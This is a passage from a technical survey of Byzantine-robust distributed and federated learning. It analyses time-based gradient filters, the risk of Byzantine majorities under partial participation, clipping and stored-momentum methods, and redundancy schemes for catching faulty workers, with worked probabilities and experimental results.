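The 2020 paper illustrates the limit with a model whose $d$ parameters must all be equal, while the loss depends only on the last one. The model can move only along the diagonal, but the gradient points along a single axis. With 100 parameters, a correct step moves the model by $\eta/10$, and a corrupt step aimed along the diagonal moves it by $\eta$. The model converges if fewer than 1 in 11 gradients are corrupt. Ordinary gradient descent has no such threshold, since an attacker who controls one gradient in a hundred can make that gradient more than a hundred times as long as a correct one.

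### How often both filters fail

In RANGE, the probability that matters is that of both filters failing, not the share of corrupt messages. Turan and colleagues first bound the probability that the filter over time fails for a given worker. Once training has run for a while, it is at most about

$$u=\exp\!\big(-W(\alpha_1-\delta)^2(p_b+p_t)\big).$$

The probability that it fails for more than $\alpha_2 n$ workers is then at most

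$$P=\sum_{k>\alpha_2 n}\binom nk u^k(1-u)^{n-k}.$$

For the ten workers in the example, this gives the following values.

| Window $W$ | Bound for one worker | Bound for both filters |
|---|---|---|
| 40 rounds | 29% | 31% |
| 200 rounds | 0.19% | 3 in a billion |
| 1,000 rounds | 3 in $10^{14}$ | Below 1 in $10^{50}$ |

The bound for 40 rounds is too pessimistic to be useful. Without a filter over time, four or more of the ten workers are Byzantine in only 12% of rounds, so the table makes the filter look harmful. Turan and colleagues give an exact count in an appendix. By that method, more than 18 of a worker's last 40 gradients are corrupt about 1.7% of the time, and both filters fail in about 1 round in 70,000.

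(Their closed formula for the smallest sufficient window, as printed, leaves out the square on $\alpha_1-\delta$. In this example, that omission alone would make the window four times too short.)

### Convergence and the remaining error

The first theorem is for strongly convex losses and workers that use the same $s$ examples in every round. If $P<1/(1+L/\mu)$, the squared distance to the minimum shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches the order of

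$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}+\frac{C_{\alpha_2}}{\sqrt s}.$$

The condition is the same as in the 2020 paper, with $P$ in place of $p$. In the example, the bound for a 40-round window allows $L/\mu$ up to about 2, while the exact count allows it up to about 70,000.

For smooth losses, convex or not, the theorem requires $P<1/2$ and a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. A correct step lowers the loss by about $\eta\|\nabla f(x_t)\|$ and a corrupt one raises it by at most about as much, so correct steps must be the majority. The average length of the gradient then falls like $1/\sqrt T$ until it reaches the same remaining error.

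The first part of that error exists even without faults. Near a minimum the true gradient is short, so a little noise can reverse the direction of its estimate. Ordinary SGD would then take a short step in the wrong direction, but RANGE's steps always have length $\eta$. The second part comes from the faults and depends on $\alpha_2$ but not on $\alpha_1$.

Yin and colleagues' lower bound on the error with a fixed set of Byzantine workers is $1/\sqrt{ns}+\delta/\sqrt s$, leaving out $d$ and logarithms. Turan and colleagues argue that RANGE can do better, because a long enough window allows $\alpha_2$ to be much smaller than $\delta$. In the example with $W=200$, the server could set $\alpha_2=0$ and take the plain mean across workers. The filter over time would fail for one or more of the ten workers in at most 1.9% of rounds, and normalisation can tolerate these failures if $L/\mu$ is below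 about 50. The error due to faults would then disappear, even though a fifth of all messages are corrupt.

Yin and colleagues' limit is for the distance to the minimum, but the theorem bounds the squared distance, which is a weaker result when the distance is small. An intermediate step of the theorem's proof also bounds the distance itself, averaged over the rounds. That bound is of the same order as the limit, with $\alpha_2$ in place of $\delta$.

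The limit assumes that some workers never send a correct gradient, so the server never gets any information about their data. With random switching, every worker eventually sends correct gradients, so the limit does not apply to RANGE.

### Fresh examples bring the floor back

RANGE loses this advantage if workers draw new examples in every round. The remaining error then has the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha_1)Wns}}+\frac{C_{\alpha_2}+C_{\alpha_1}(1+C_{\alpha_2})}{\sqrt s}.$$

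The first part is smaller than before because the window now averages many independent gradients. But a longer window cannot remove the second part, because it contains $C_{\alpha_1}$ and $\alpha_1$ must be larger than $\delta$.

Karimireddy and colleagues' two problems with the same messages show why some error has to remain. The occasional −5s among the zeros are legitimate gradients in Problem A and faults in Problem B. A filter over time discards them in both, which is wrong in Problem A. If each worker reuses the same examples, its correct gradient hardly changes from one round to the next, so a worker that usually sends 0 and occasionally sends −5 must be faulty. If workers use fresh examples each round, correct gradients can also vary this way, so the server cannot tell whether the worker is faulty.

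Turan and colleagues compare the two settings on a regression problem with 100 parameters and ten workers. Fresh examples gave the better result when 9% of messages were corrupt, and fixed examples were better at 20%. By their rule of thumb, fresh examples should help only if $C_{\alpha_1}$ is below about 0.14, but it was about 4.5 in the test where they helped, so the theory seems to overestimate the harm.

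### Experiments outside the theorem

In the main regression experiment, a fifth of messages were corrupt and faults lasted ten rounds on average. Byzantine workers sent a vector that was twice as long as the true gradient and pushed the model directly away from the solution.

| Window | $\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_2$ | Result after 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.1 | Diverged |
| 1 | – | 0.3 | Converged |
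| 1 | – | 0.4 | Converged, slightly less well |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Best |

The first version failed because it dropped only one of ten workers, and two or more were Byzantine in 62% of rounds. With a window of 100 rounds, the server could again drop just one worker, and averaging the other nine reduced the noise.

The second experiment trained a small neural network on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 200 workers and a window of 50 rounds. Byzantine workers multiplied their gradients by a number between −5 and −15. When 20% of messages were corrupt, ordinary SGD learned almost nothing. RANGE was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than norm clipping, which shortens long gradients, and 6.3 points more accurate than the median. When 43% of messages were corrupt, the median failed too, and RANGE was 8.3 points more accurate than norm clipping.

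Bias is probably a bigger problem for the median than rounds with a Byzantine majority, which Turan and colleagues blame for its failure. With these numbers, only about 2% of rounds have such a majority. But if 43% of the values lie far above the rest, the median of all values is higher than about seven-eighths of the loyal workers' values.

The theorems do not cover any of the tests in which RANGE filtered faults over time. In the regression experiment, more than 30 of a worker's last 100 gradients are corrupt roughly a fifth of the time, so the filter fails for two or more of the ten workers in about 60% of rounds. The theorem allows this in less than half of rounds at best. In the EMNIST experiment, both filters fail in nearly every round. RANGE still worked because a failed filter does limited harm when the corrupt vectors are of moderate size. If 35 of 100 stored gradients are corrupt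 and the filter drops 30 of them, the other five are averaged with 65 correct ones. If those five are twice as long as the correct ones and point the opposite way, they shorten the average by about a fifth but do not reverse it. An attacker that sent enormous vectors could choose the direction of the step in all the rounds counted above.

### Why memory helps here and hurts momentum

Worker momentum averages a worker's old gradients, while RANGE takes something close to their median. At $\beta=0.9$, a single gradient of −1000 distorts a worker's momentum for dozens of rounds. A filter over the last 40 rounds drops the −1000 in that round and every later one.

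RANGE's filter, by contrast, has a sharp limit on the length of fault it can withstand. With $W=40$ and $\alpha_1=0.45$, an isolated fault of up to 18 rounds has no lasting effect. If the fault lasts 25 rounds, the filter fails from the 19th round and keeps failing for 21 rounds after the worker recovers, until enough corrupt gradients have left the window. It fails in 28 rounds, three more than if the server had kept no history. The window must be more than twice as long as any fault the filter is to withstand, because $\alpha_1$ must be below one half.

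With random faults the window must be even longer, because several episodes can fall close together. In the example, the bound of 3 in a billion requires a window of 200 rounds, which is 80 times the length of an average episode. If workers switched a hundred times less often and a fifth of messages were still corrupt, an average episode would last 250 rounds and the same bound would require a window of 20,000 rounds.

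Long windows slow training down. Each step has length $\eta$, so while a gradient is in the window, the model moves by at most $\eta(W-1)$ and the true gradient changes by at most $L\eta(W-1)$. If the steps are too large, the filter returns a gradient that was right for an earlier model, even if no worker has failed. The step size therefore has to shrink roughly in proportion to $1/W$, so a window of 200 rounds needs about five times as many rounds of training as one of 40.

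The server also has to store $nW$ gradients, whereas with momentum each worker stores a single vector. For the 200 workers and 50 rounds of the EMNIST test, that is 10,000 gradients, which would need about 20 terabytes for a model with a billion parameters in a 16-bit format. Turan and colleagues name storage as a drawback and leave a filter that needs less of it to future work.

Dorfman and colleagues did not include RANGE in their test with random fault episodes on CIFAR-10, so there is no direct comparison with DynaBRO.

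### When faults are not random

*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) argues that if the set of Byzantine workers can change every round, past messages do not help identify them. RANGE does not contradict this, because it uses past messages to estimate what each worker would send if it were loyal, not to identify Byzantine workers. This estimate works only if every worker is loyal most of the time.

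An attacker that chooses the timing can do far more damage with the same number of corrupt messages. Suppose the 2020 method uses exact gradients and a step size of $\eta_0/t$, and 5% of gradients are corrupt. If the corrupt gradients arrive at random, the model converges as long as $L/\mu$ is below 19. If the attacker sends them all in the last 5% of rounds, it can move the model by $\eta_0\ln(1/0.95)$, or about $0.05\,\eta_0$, however long training runs.

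In *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) make no assumption about how or when gradients become corrupt. They bound the regret, which is how much more loss a method accumulates over $T$ rounds than the best fixed parameters $u$ would. When the server knows a limit $G$ on the length of the true gradients, their bound is of order $\|u\|\,G\,(\sqrt T+k)$, where $k$ measures the total corruption. The average regret per round goes to zero if $k$ grows more slowly than $T$. If a constant share of gradients is corrupt, $k$ normally grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound no longer guarantees this.

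Limiting how long faults last and how soon they recur can also guarantee enough correct gradients in a window, without relying on randomness. Suppose no fault lasts more than 10 rounds and each is followed by at least 30 correct ones. Any 40 consecutive rounds then contain at most 10 corrupt gradients from the same worker, even if an attacker chooses the timing, and a filter with $\alpha_1=0.25$ never fails. The minimum of 30 correct rounds resembles what Bonomi and colleagues require of a process that is correct infinitely often, but their model doesn't limit how long a fault may last.

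The bound on $P$ also requires workers to fail independently. Turan and colleagues' example of users who type in another language after work violates this assumption, because users in the same time zone switch together. If all workers are Byzantine at the same time for a fifth of the rounds, both filters fail in a large share of rounds, even though each worker has the same $\delta$ as before.

Finally, $p_b$ has to be smaller than $p_t$, since otherwise workers are Byzantine at least half the time and most of a long window may be corrupt. The server needs only an upper limit for $p_b$ and a lower limit for $p_t$, not the exact values. The closer $p_b$ is to $p_t$, the longer the window has to be. With $p_b=0.15$ and $p_t=0.2$, as in the harder EMNIST test, reducing $u$ to 0.19% takes about 3,500 rounds even with $\alpha_1$ close to one half.

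A worker with a permanent fault has $p_t=0$, so no window is long enough for the filter over time to handle it. The filter across workers can still remove a few such workers if $\alpha_2$ is large enough to cover both them and any temporary failures of the filter over time. Setting $\alpha_2$ close to zero is therefore safe only if every worker recovers.

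## When workers take part in only some rounds

The server can face a different set of Byzantine workers each round even if the same workers are Byzantine throughout. In federated learning, the server usually hears from only some of the workers in each round, which is known as partial participation. Workers such as phones may be offline or low on battery, and the server may contact only a sample of workers to reduce communication. The mix of loyal and Byzantine workers therefore varies from round to round, and sometimes most of the participating workers are Byzantine.

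### How often Byzantine workers are in the majority

Suppose $q$ of $n$ workers are Byzantine and the server picks $m$ workers at random. The number of Byzantine workers among them follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(j\text{ Byzantine})=\binom qj\binom{n-q}{m-j}\Big/\binom nm .$$

There are 75,287,520 ways to sample five workers from 100. If 10 of the 100 are Byzantine, three of the five are Byzantine in 480,600 of these samples, four in 18,900 and all five in 252. The chance of a Byzantine majority is therefore 499,752 in 75,287,520, or about 0.66% per round. The chance of at least one Byzantine majority in 1,000 rounds is $1-(1-0.0066)^{1000}$, or about 99.9%.

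| Workers sampled | Byzantine majority in a given round | At least once in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Practically certain |
| 3 | 2.6% | Practically certain |
| 5 | 0.66% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.16% | 80% |
| 11 | 0.0067% | 6.5% |
| 15 | 0.00014% | 0.14% |
| 21 or more | Impossible | Impossible |

The chance in the last row is zero because the set of faulty workers is fixed at ten, and ten workers can't be a majority of 21. If each of the 100 workers fails independently in 10% of rounds, the chance of a faulty majority in a sample of five is similar (0.86%), but no sample size brings it to zero.

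### Broken assumptions and failed models

Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, call this risk "dynamic participation exposure". Their paper is mainly analytical, with a few small simulations. A round is exposed if the Byzantine share of the workers present reaches $\tau$, the share at which the aggregation rule's guarantee ends. They assume that each worker attends independently with probability $a$, so the number present varies too. The chance that a round with at least one worker is exposed is then

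$$\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\binom nm a^m(1-a)^{n-m}}{1-(1-a)^n}\;\sum_{j\ge\tau m}\binom qj\binom{n-q}{m-j}\Big/\binom nm .$$

The paper's main example has 200 workers, 30 of them Byzantine, and a threshold of $\tau=0.33$. The formula gives the following values for $\tau=0.33$ and $\tau=0.5$.

| Attendance | Average number present | Exposed at τ = 0.33 | Exposed at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2% | 0.03% |
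| 3% | 6 | 16% | 5% |
| 2% | 4 | 21% | 10% |
| 1% | 2 | 24% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 16% | 16% |

Lower attendance usually raises the risk, because the share of Byzantine workers varies more in small groups. But when attendance is extremely low, nearly every round that takes place has only one worker. That worker is Byzantine with probability 15%, so the risk falls back towards 15%.

Maric and Abbas stress that an exposed round breaks an assumption but does not necessarily ruin the model. The damage also depends on the attack, the aggregation rule, the loyal messages and the state of the model. Under their threshold, more than half of the exposed rounds at 2% attendance still have a loyal majority. For example, a round with one Byzantine worker among three counts as exposed, but the median can handle it.

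In the paper's simulation of 300 rounds, Byzantine workers flipped the signs of their updates and the server took the coordinate-wise median. The error fell below 0.001 at 30% attendance but levelled off near 0.01 at 3%. (The paper gives exposure in the 3% runs as about 21%, but its formula gives 16%.) Skipping every round with fewer than eight workers made the error fall smoothly but slowly, since about three-quarters of rounds were skipped. Saving updates until eight had arrived reduced the error about as fast as using no protection, and it avoided the later jumps in the error. Eight is not always enough, though, because when exactly eight of these workers are present, at least half of them are Byzantine about 2% of the time.

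### Attackers who wait for the right round

The formula assumes that Byzantine workers attend as often as loyal ones. An attacker can instead keep its workers available at all times. If ten Byzantine workers always attend and 90 loyal workers attend 10% of the time, an average round has ten Byzantine workers and nine loyal ones.

An attacker can also stay away, or behave correctly, until few loyal workers are present. Maric and Abbas say a 2024 attack called SNOOP uses this strategy, holding back when many workers take part and concentrating its poisoned updates in rounds when few do. They give no results for SNOOP, and their reference list names the wrong co-authors for at least one other paper, so their description of the attack needs checking against the original source.

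The evidence for a related attack is firmer. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) tested Byzantine workers that follow the protocol until they form a majority of the workers sampled in a round. Each then sends the vector that would move the model back to its starting point. With 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, and four sampled per round, the Byzantine workers have a majority in only 3.2% of rounds. The attack still kept an unprotected method from making lasting progress, even though all workers had the same data.

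Other studies examine when attackers appear during training. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), malicious participants joined only from round 75 of 200. They did the most damage when they were present as often as possible in those late rounds. When their number dropped sharply from one round to the next, the model could recover much of its accuracy within a few rounds. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* that attackers do more harm and resist defences better if they vary the number of malicious workers during training.

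### Sampling enough workers

The simplest defence is a sample large enough that a Byzantine majority is unlikely to occur at any point in training. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how large. If the chance of even one such round in $T$ may be at most $\rho$, it is enough to sample

$$m\ge\frac{2\ln(4T/\rho)}{\ln\frac{1}{4\delta(1-\delta)}}+2$$

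workers. For $\delta=0.1$, $\rho=0.01$ and 500 rounds, this gives 26 workers. A million rounds require only 41, because $T$ appears inside a logarithm. The total number of workers doesn't appear at all, so 26 are enough for a population of millions too. A larger Byzantine fraction matters much more. At $\delta=0.4$, 500 rounds require about 600 workers.

A small sample weakens the guarantee even if loyal workers remain the majority in it. For a sample of 26 from 150 workers, Allouah and colleagues set the aggregation rule to tolerate up to 11 Byzantine workers, because some round may include that many. The trimmed mean's proven $\kappa$ is then about 62, compared with 0.84 if all 150 workers take part. Larger samples reduce $\kappa$, but with diminishing returns. With 1,000 workers, 20% of them Byzantine, a sample of about 200 gives an error of the same order as full participation.

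The error floor is of order $\kappa(\sigma^2/H+\zeta^2)$, where $H$ is the number of training steps each worker takes on its own data before it reports, and $\zeta^2$ again measures how much the loyal workers' data differ. More local steps average out noise if the steps are small. In experiments with handwritten characters and small images, more local steps improved accuracy under the stronger attacks. When 30 of 150 workers were Byzantine, training failed if the server sampled fewer than 30 workers.

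This defence works only if the server chooses the sample at random and the chosen workers reply. If loyal workers are often offline while Byzantine workers always answer, the calculation no longer holds.

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, do not need the sample to be random, but they require it to be more than four times as large as the total number of Byzantine workers. With ten Byzantine workers, the server must hear from at least 41 workers, so fewer than a quarter of them are Byzantine even if all ten are in the sample. (According to Malinovsky and colleagues, the version published in 2021 requires a factor of three.) The server uses a filter from high-dimensional statistics to look for a large group of updates with little spread in any direction.

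Their error does not vanish, however long training runs. The floor on the squared gradient is of order

$$H\zeta^2+\frac{H\sigma^2}{b}\Big(1+\frac dm\Big),$$

where $b$ is the number of examples per gradient and $d$ the number of parameters. This leaves out a factor that depends on the Byzantine fraction but never falls below 1. The floor therefore remains even without Byzantine workers, and it rises with the number of local steps instead of falling. With a million parameters and 1,000 sampled workers, the factor $1+d/m$ is about 1,000.

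The guarantee can also fail, with a probability that grows with the number of rounds. Malinovsky and colleagues consider a million rounds with a sample of 5,000 workers, a sixth of them Byzantine. The bound on the failure probability is then over 700, which is meaningless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Getting the bound below 1% would take about 12,700 workers per round. The problem disappears if every worker computes gradients on all its data, since both the failure probability and $\sigma$ are then zero.

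### Clipping gradient differences

Malinovsky and colleagues accept that Byzantine workers will be in the majority in some rounds, and they limit what those workers can do then. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, keeps a running estimate $v_t$ of the gradient on the server and moves the model along it. It then updates the estimate in one of two ways.

- In most rounds, the server samples a few workers. Each computes how much its gradient has changed between the old and the new parameters, using the same examples for both. The server clips any change that is too long, combines the changes with a robust rule and adds the result to $v_t$.
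- With a small probability $p$, the server samples a larger group. These workers compute gradients on all their data, and the server replaces $v_t$ with a robust combination of them.

If worker $i$ reports a change $u_i$, the clipped version is

$$\min\Big(1,\frac{\lambda}{\|u_i\|}\Big)\,u_i,\qquad \lambda=2L\,\|x_{t+1}-x_t\| .$$

The limit works because the server can compute how far the model has just moved. If no example's gradient can change faster than $L$, a loyal worker's change is at most $L\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|$, half the limit, so clipping doesn't alter it. If workers also compress their messages to save bandwidth, clipping can affect loyal workers' messages too. Suppose $L=1$ and the model has moved by 0.01. The true gradient has changed by at most 0.01, and a sample made up entirely of Byzantine workers can change the estimate by at most about 0.02. Without clipping, it could change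 the estimate by any amount. The limit shrinks as the model converges and its steps get shorter.

The larger rounds are needed because clipping alone would still let small errors build up. They happen once every $1/p$ rounds on average and discard the old estimate. Byzantine workers must always make up less than half of the group in these rounds, so if 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine, the group needs at least 21 workers.

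If the first estimate is accurate, the squared gradient at the model from a randomly chosen round is at most of the order

$$\frac{\Delta}{\eta T}+\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{p},$$

where $\Delta$ is again the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The first term falls like $1/T$, faster than the $1/\sqrt T$ of worker momentum, because the workers regularly compute gradients without noise. If all loyal workers have the same data, $\zeta$ is zero and there is no floor.

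Both terms become worse when the larger rounds are rare. The step size $\eta$ must be proportional to $p$, and with the theorem's constants it is at most about $1/(1900L)$ for $p=0.01$. The floor is also about 100 times as high as with $p=1$. Allouah and colleagues object that $p$ must be roughly one divided by the number of examples per worker to keep the computation manageable, so workers with a lot of data would have a very high floor.

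In the test with 20 workers and four sampled per round, the clipped method converged to the exact solution despite the attack that sends the model back to its start. It also needed less total computation than a version that used all 20 workers in every round. But the model was a simple classifier with a strongly convex loss. For neural networks, computing full gradients takes a lot of computation and variance reduction tends to work poorly, so the paper uses a version that clips the difference between each worker's momentum and the server's previous estimate. This version did well on handwritten digits but has no convergence proof. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026), a thesis by the same lead author under another spelling, adds an analysis of the original method without full gradients.

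### Keeping the momentum of absent workers

Worker momentum doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the server may still sample a Byzantine majority. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025), the server stores the last momentum it received from each worker. In each round, it applies the robust rule to all $n$ vectors, including those of absent workers. If 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine, they therefore supply a tenth of the rule's input, regardless of which workers take part in the round.

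Their method, DeMoA, shrinks every stored momentum by the same factor in each round, and workers that attend also add a new gradient:

$$m_{t,i}=\big(1-a(1-\beta)\big)\,m_{t-1,i}+\begin{cases}(1-\beta)\,g_{t,i}&\text{if worker } i \text{ attends},\\0&\text{if it is absent.}\end{cases}$$

With $\beta=0.9$ and each worker taking part in 10% of rounds on average, every worker's momentum shrinks by 1% per round, whether or not the worker takes part. A worker that takes part adds 10% of its gradient, which also averages 1% per round. Shrinking the momentum by 10% only when the worker takes part would give the same average shrinkage, but the amount in each round would depend on chance, which would add noise in proportion to the size of the stored momentum.

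Otsuka and colleagues prove that the squared gradient falls like $1/\sqrt{aT}$ down to a floor of order $\delta\zeta^2$. At 10% attendance, training therefore needs about ten times as many rounds as at full attendance, but each worker computes about the same number of gradients. The floor does not rise when attendance falls, unlike the $1/p$ factor in the clipping method, and it vanishes if the loyal workers have the same data. The theorem requires every worker to attend the first round. It also limits the Byzantine fraction. In the paper's noise-free example, the limit is $\delta<1/(600(1-a))$, which is less than 0.2% at 10% attendance. With noisy gradients and a long run, $\beta$ moves closer to 1 and the limit becomes less strict.

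The experiments used much harsher conditions than that example, with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25 and a 10% chance of each worker taking part in a round. Byzantine workers then make up the majority of participants in about 7% of rounds. On CIFAR-10, robust versions of ordinary federated training, with and without momentum, collapsed during the first pass through the data. DeMoA reached the highest accuracy in most settings, ahead of the clipped momentum method, though it did poorly with some aggregation rules.

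Storing momentum makes the effect of an intermittent fault last longer. In DeMoA at $\beta=0.9$ and 10% attendance, the effect of one bad gradient takes 69 rounds to halve, compared with about 7 at full attendance, and the server keeps using the bad vector while the worker is away. The proof assumes the same workers are Byzantine throughout, so it does not cover workers that fail and recover.

The method also needs workers to come back. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a system with hundreds of millions of devices may sample only a few thousand per update, so it is unlikely to sample the same device twice. If it samples 3,000 out of 300 million, each device takes part about once in 100,000 rounds. An attacker with a single device can then do little, but any worker's history also gives the server almost no information. Allouah and colleagues say this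 is why their method doesn't use momentum, and they leave open whether the part of the floor caused by gradient noise can be removed when workers rarely return.

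## Catching a worker that behaves correctly most of the time

A robust aggregation rule limits the effect of a bad message but doesn't remove the worker that sent it. The server can instead try to identify the faulty worker. This is hard when every worker draws its own examples, because a loyal worker's gradient may then differ from the rest as much as a bad one does. But two workers that compute the gradient of the same examples at the same parameters should get the same result. If they don't, at least one of them is faulty. This method only works if the server can give any example to any worker, so it suits a data centre or public data but not hospitals that don't share their records.

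### Several workers, one gradient

*Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) proposes two schemes of this kind. In the deterministic one, the server gives every example to $q+1$ workers, where $q$ is the largest possible number of Byzantine workers. At least one copy of each gradient is then correct, so a wrong copy always causes a disagreement. When copies disagree, the server gives the example to $q$ more workers. At least $q+1$ of the $2q+1$ copies are now correct, so the server takes the majority value as the gradient and permanently removes the workers that sent a different one.

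If up to ten workers may be Byzantine, the workers compute every gradient 11 times even when nobody misbehaves. No deterministic scheme can work with fewer copies in every round, since ten Byzantine workers could all return the same wrong gradient.

Each worker can combine its gradients into one message instead of sending them separately. Suppose there are three workers, at most one of them Byzantine, and three examples with gradients $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$. Worker 1 sends $g_1+2g_2$, worker 2 sends $g_3-g_2$, and worker 3 sends $-g_1-2g_3$. The server can compute the sum of the three gradients from any two of these messages, for instance by adding the first two or by taking half the difference between the first and the third. If one message is wrong, the sums computed from different pairs do not match.

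The server ends up with the exact gradient of the batch, so faults cause no error floor. Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound does not apply, because it assumes that the server cannot have a gradient recomputed. Their two problems produce the same messages, but recomputation would distinguish them, because a second worker given the same example could reproduce a legitimate −5 but not an invented one.

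Gupta and Vaidya assume that the same workers are Byzantine throughout. The vote uses only the current round's gradients, so it doesn't need this assumption, but the removal rule does. Each time the server removes a culprit, it lowers $q$ by one. If it started with $q=1$, every example then goes to a single worker, and the server checks no gradients for the rest of the run. In a cluster where a different machine fails every few hundred rounds, the second fault would go unnoticed. The server could keep $q$ unchanged, but the workers would have to keep computing the extra copies until the end.

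### Checking at random

In the randomised scheme, each example normally goes to one worker. Once the gradients have arrived, the server decides with probability $c$ to run the full check on that round. A Byzantine worker therefore cannot base the gradient it sends on whether the round will be checked.

Gupta and Vaidya measure efficiency as the share of computed gradients that the server uses in the update. On average over the rounds, it is at least

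$$1-c\,\frac{2q}{2q+1},$$

or about 90% for $q=10$ and $c=10\%$. This figure makes checks look cheap because it gives every round equal weight, although a checked round takes far more work. If the batch stays the same size, a check multiplies that round's computation by at least 11, and the whole run costs at least $1+cq=2$ times as much as it would without checks.

Fewer checks save work but let more faulty updates through. Gupta and Vaidya suggest adjusting $c$ during training, with more checks while the loss is high. For ten Byzantine workers that each tamper in 1% of rounds, their formula gives $c=8\%$ at a loss of 2.3, the loss of a ten-class classifier that is guessing. At a loss of 0.1, it gives 0.1%. An attacker that waits until late in training would face almost no checks. The formula also requires the server to know how often Byzantine workers tamper.

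### How long a part-time attacker lasts

If a worker tampers with probability $p$ in each round and the server checks with probability $c$, the worker escapes detection for $T$ rounds with probability

$$(1-pc)^T .$$

The table assumes that $c=10\%$ and that a check always exposes a tampered gradient.

| Rounds with tampering | Undetected after 1,000 rounds | Undetected after 5,000 rounds | Bad gradients accepted in 5,000 rounds, on average |
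|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Practically never | Practically never | 9.0 |
| 10% | 0.004% | Practically never | 9.0 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 8.9 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 3.5 |

Tampering less often delays detection but does not get more bad gradients into the model. Each bad gradient has a $c=10\%$ chance of exposing the worker, so on average $(1-c)/c=9$ get through before the server catches one, however far apart they are. The average is lower if the run ends first. With $c=1\%$, it would be up to 99.

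An attacker that wants to ruin the model therefore gains nothing just by spacing out the bad gradients, but it can gain by choosing when to send them. Gupta and Vaidya argue that a worker which eventually stops tampering does no harm, because SGD converges from any starting point. But a real run ends after a fixed number of rounds. If a worker behaves until the final five rounds and then tampers in all of them, 3.7 bad gradients get through on average, and the model has no time to recover.

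A lazy worker wants to save money rather than do damage. *SEDULity* (2025), a proposal for rewarding workers that train models for a blockchain, examines when random checks make it unprofitable to skip part of a task. Suppose a task pays 100 and costs 80 to compute, and the server checks one randomly chosen stage of it. A worker that skips a tenth of the stages saves 8 but has a 10% chance of losing the 100. Its expected profit falls from 20 to 18, so it is better off doing all the work.

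The calculation changes if the server pays after every round, because a worker has less future income to lose as the run nears its end. Suppose each round pays a worker 100 and costs it 80, and a worker caught skipping gets nothing for that round and loses its place. With $c=10\%$, the most profitable plan is to work honestly until 15 rounds are left and then skip the rest. The server can prevent this by holding back part of the pay until the run ends.

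### Using agreement between workers

The methods in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) check which workers agree with each other. In the first, Aspis, the server splits each batch into parts and gives a different part to each possible group of, say, three workers. With 15 workers there are 455 parts, each worker computes 91 of them, and any two workers have 13 in common.

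The server links two workers if they agree on every part they share. Loyal workers always agree, so they form a group of at least $n-q$ workers, all linked to each other. If one such group is larger than all the others, the server trusts its members and ignores the remaining workers. Byzantine workers that corrupt everything they compute have no links to loyal workers, so the server identifies them in a single round.

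Colluding workers can avoid this by disagreeing with only some of the loyal ones. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 of seven are Byzantine. They contradict workers 4, 5 and 6 but always agree with worker 7. The server finds two groups of four, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and cannot determine which is loyal, so it falls back on a majority vote for each part, followed by a median over the parts. Konstantinidis and colleagues prove that $q$ colluders can corrupt at most $\frac12\binom{2q}{3}$ parts. For three colluders among 15 workers, that is 10 of 455, or 2.2%, whereas they would control 20% of the messages if each worker computed its own share. For seven colluders the figures are 40% and 47%, so the gain is small. The bound applies to each round separately, so the Byzantine set may change from round to round.

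Aspis needs large batches to fill 455 parts, and large batches can make training slower and less accurate. The second method, Aspis+, needs only 35 parts for 15 workers, and every pair of workers shares exactly one. The server reshuffles the groups in each round and records disagreements over a window of 15 rounds. A loyal worker disagrees only with Byzantine ones, so the server ignores any worker that has disagreed with more than $q$ others. The server clears the record when the window ends.

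Reshuffling exposes workers that return wrong results only when they can win the vote. If two Byzantine workers share a part with a loyal one, they outvote it, but each of them then has a disagreement with a loyal worker. With $q=2$, both are exposed once they have contradicted three different loyal workers.

Aspis+ assumes that the same workers stay faulty throughout a window. If the faulty set changes halfway through, a loyal worker may have disagreed with both the old faulty workers and the new ones, up to $2q$ in total, and be flagged as Byzantine. In that case the server keeps only the $q$ most recently flagged workers. Konstantinidis and colleagues picked a new random Byzantine set every 50 rounds, and the server found all its members within about five rounds. Detecting a set that stays fixed for 50 rounds is much easier than catching a worker that fails in one round out of a hundred.

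Detecting such a worker may be unnecessary, however. If one of three copies is wrong, a majority vote discards it and the model is unharmed, whether the cause was an attack or a flipped bit. Redundancy corrects accidental faults without identifying which workers to trust, as long as those faults rarely hit two workers assigned the same part.

In tests with 15 workers on CIFAR-10, Aspis beat a plain median and an earlier redundancy method by at least 35% in accuracy when the attackers used "A Little Is Enough". It did less well against simple reversed gradients, which the other methods could often handle with smaller batches. Training with Aspis took up to five times as long as with other methods.

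Comparing gradients also requires some tolerance, because two healthy GPUs may round differently. Konstantinidis and colleagues treat gradients as equal if they differ by less than one part in 100,000. The worst faulty machine in Ma and colleagues' tests was off by about 5%, or 5,000 times that limit. This comparison would have caught the error, even though taking a median could fail to filter it out because of gradient noise.

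### Scores and earned trust

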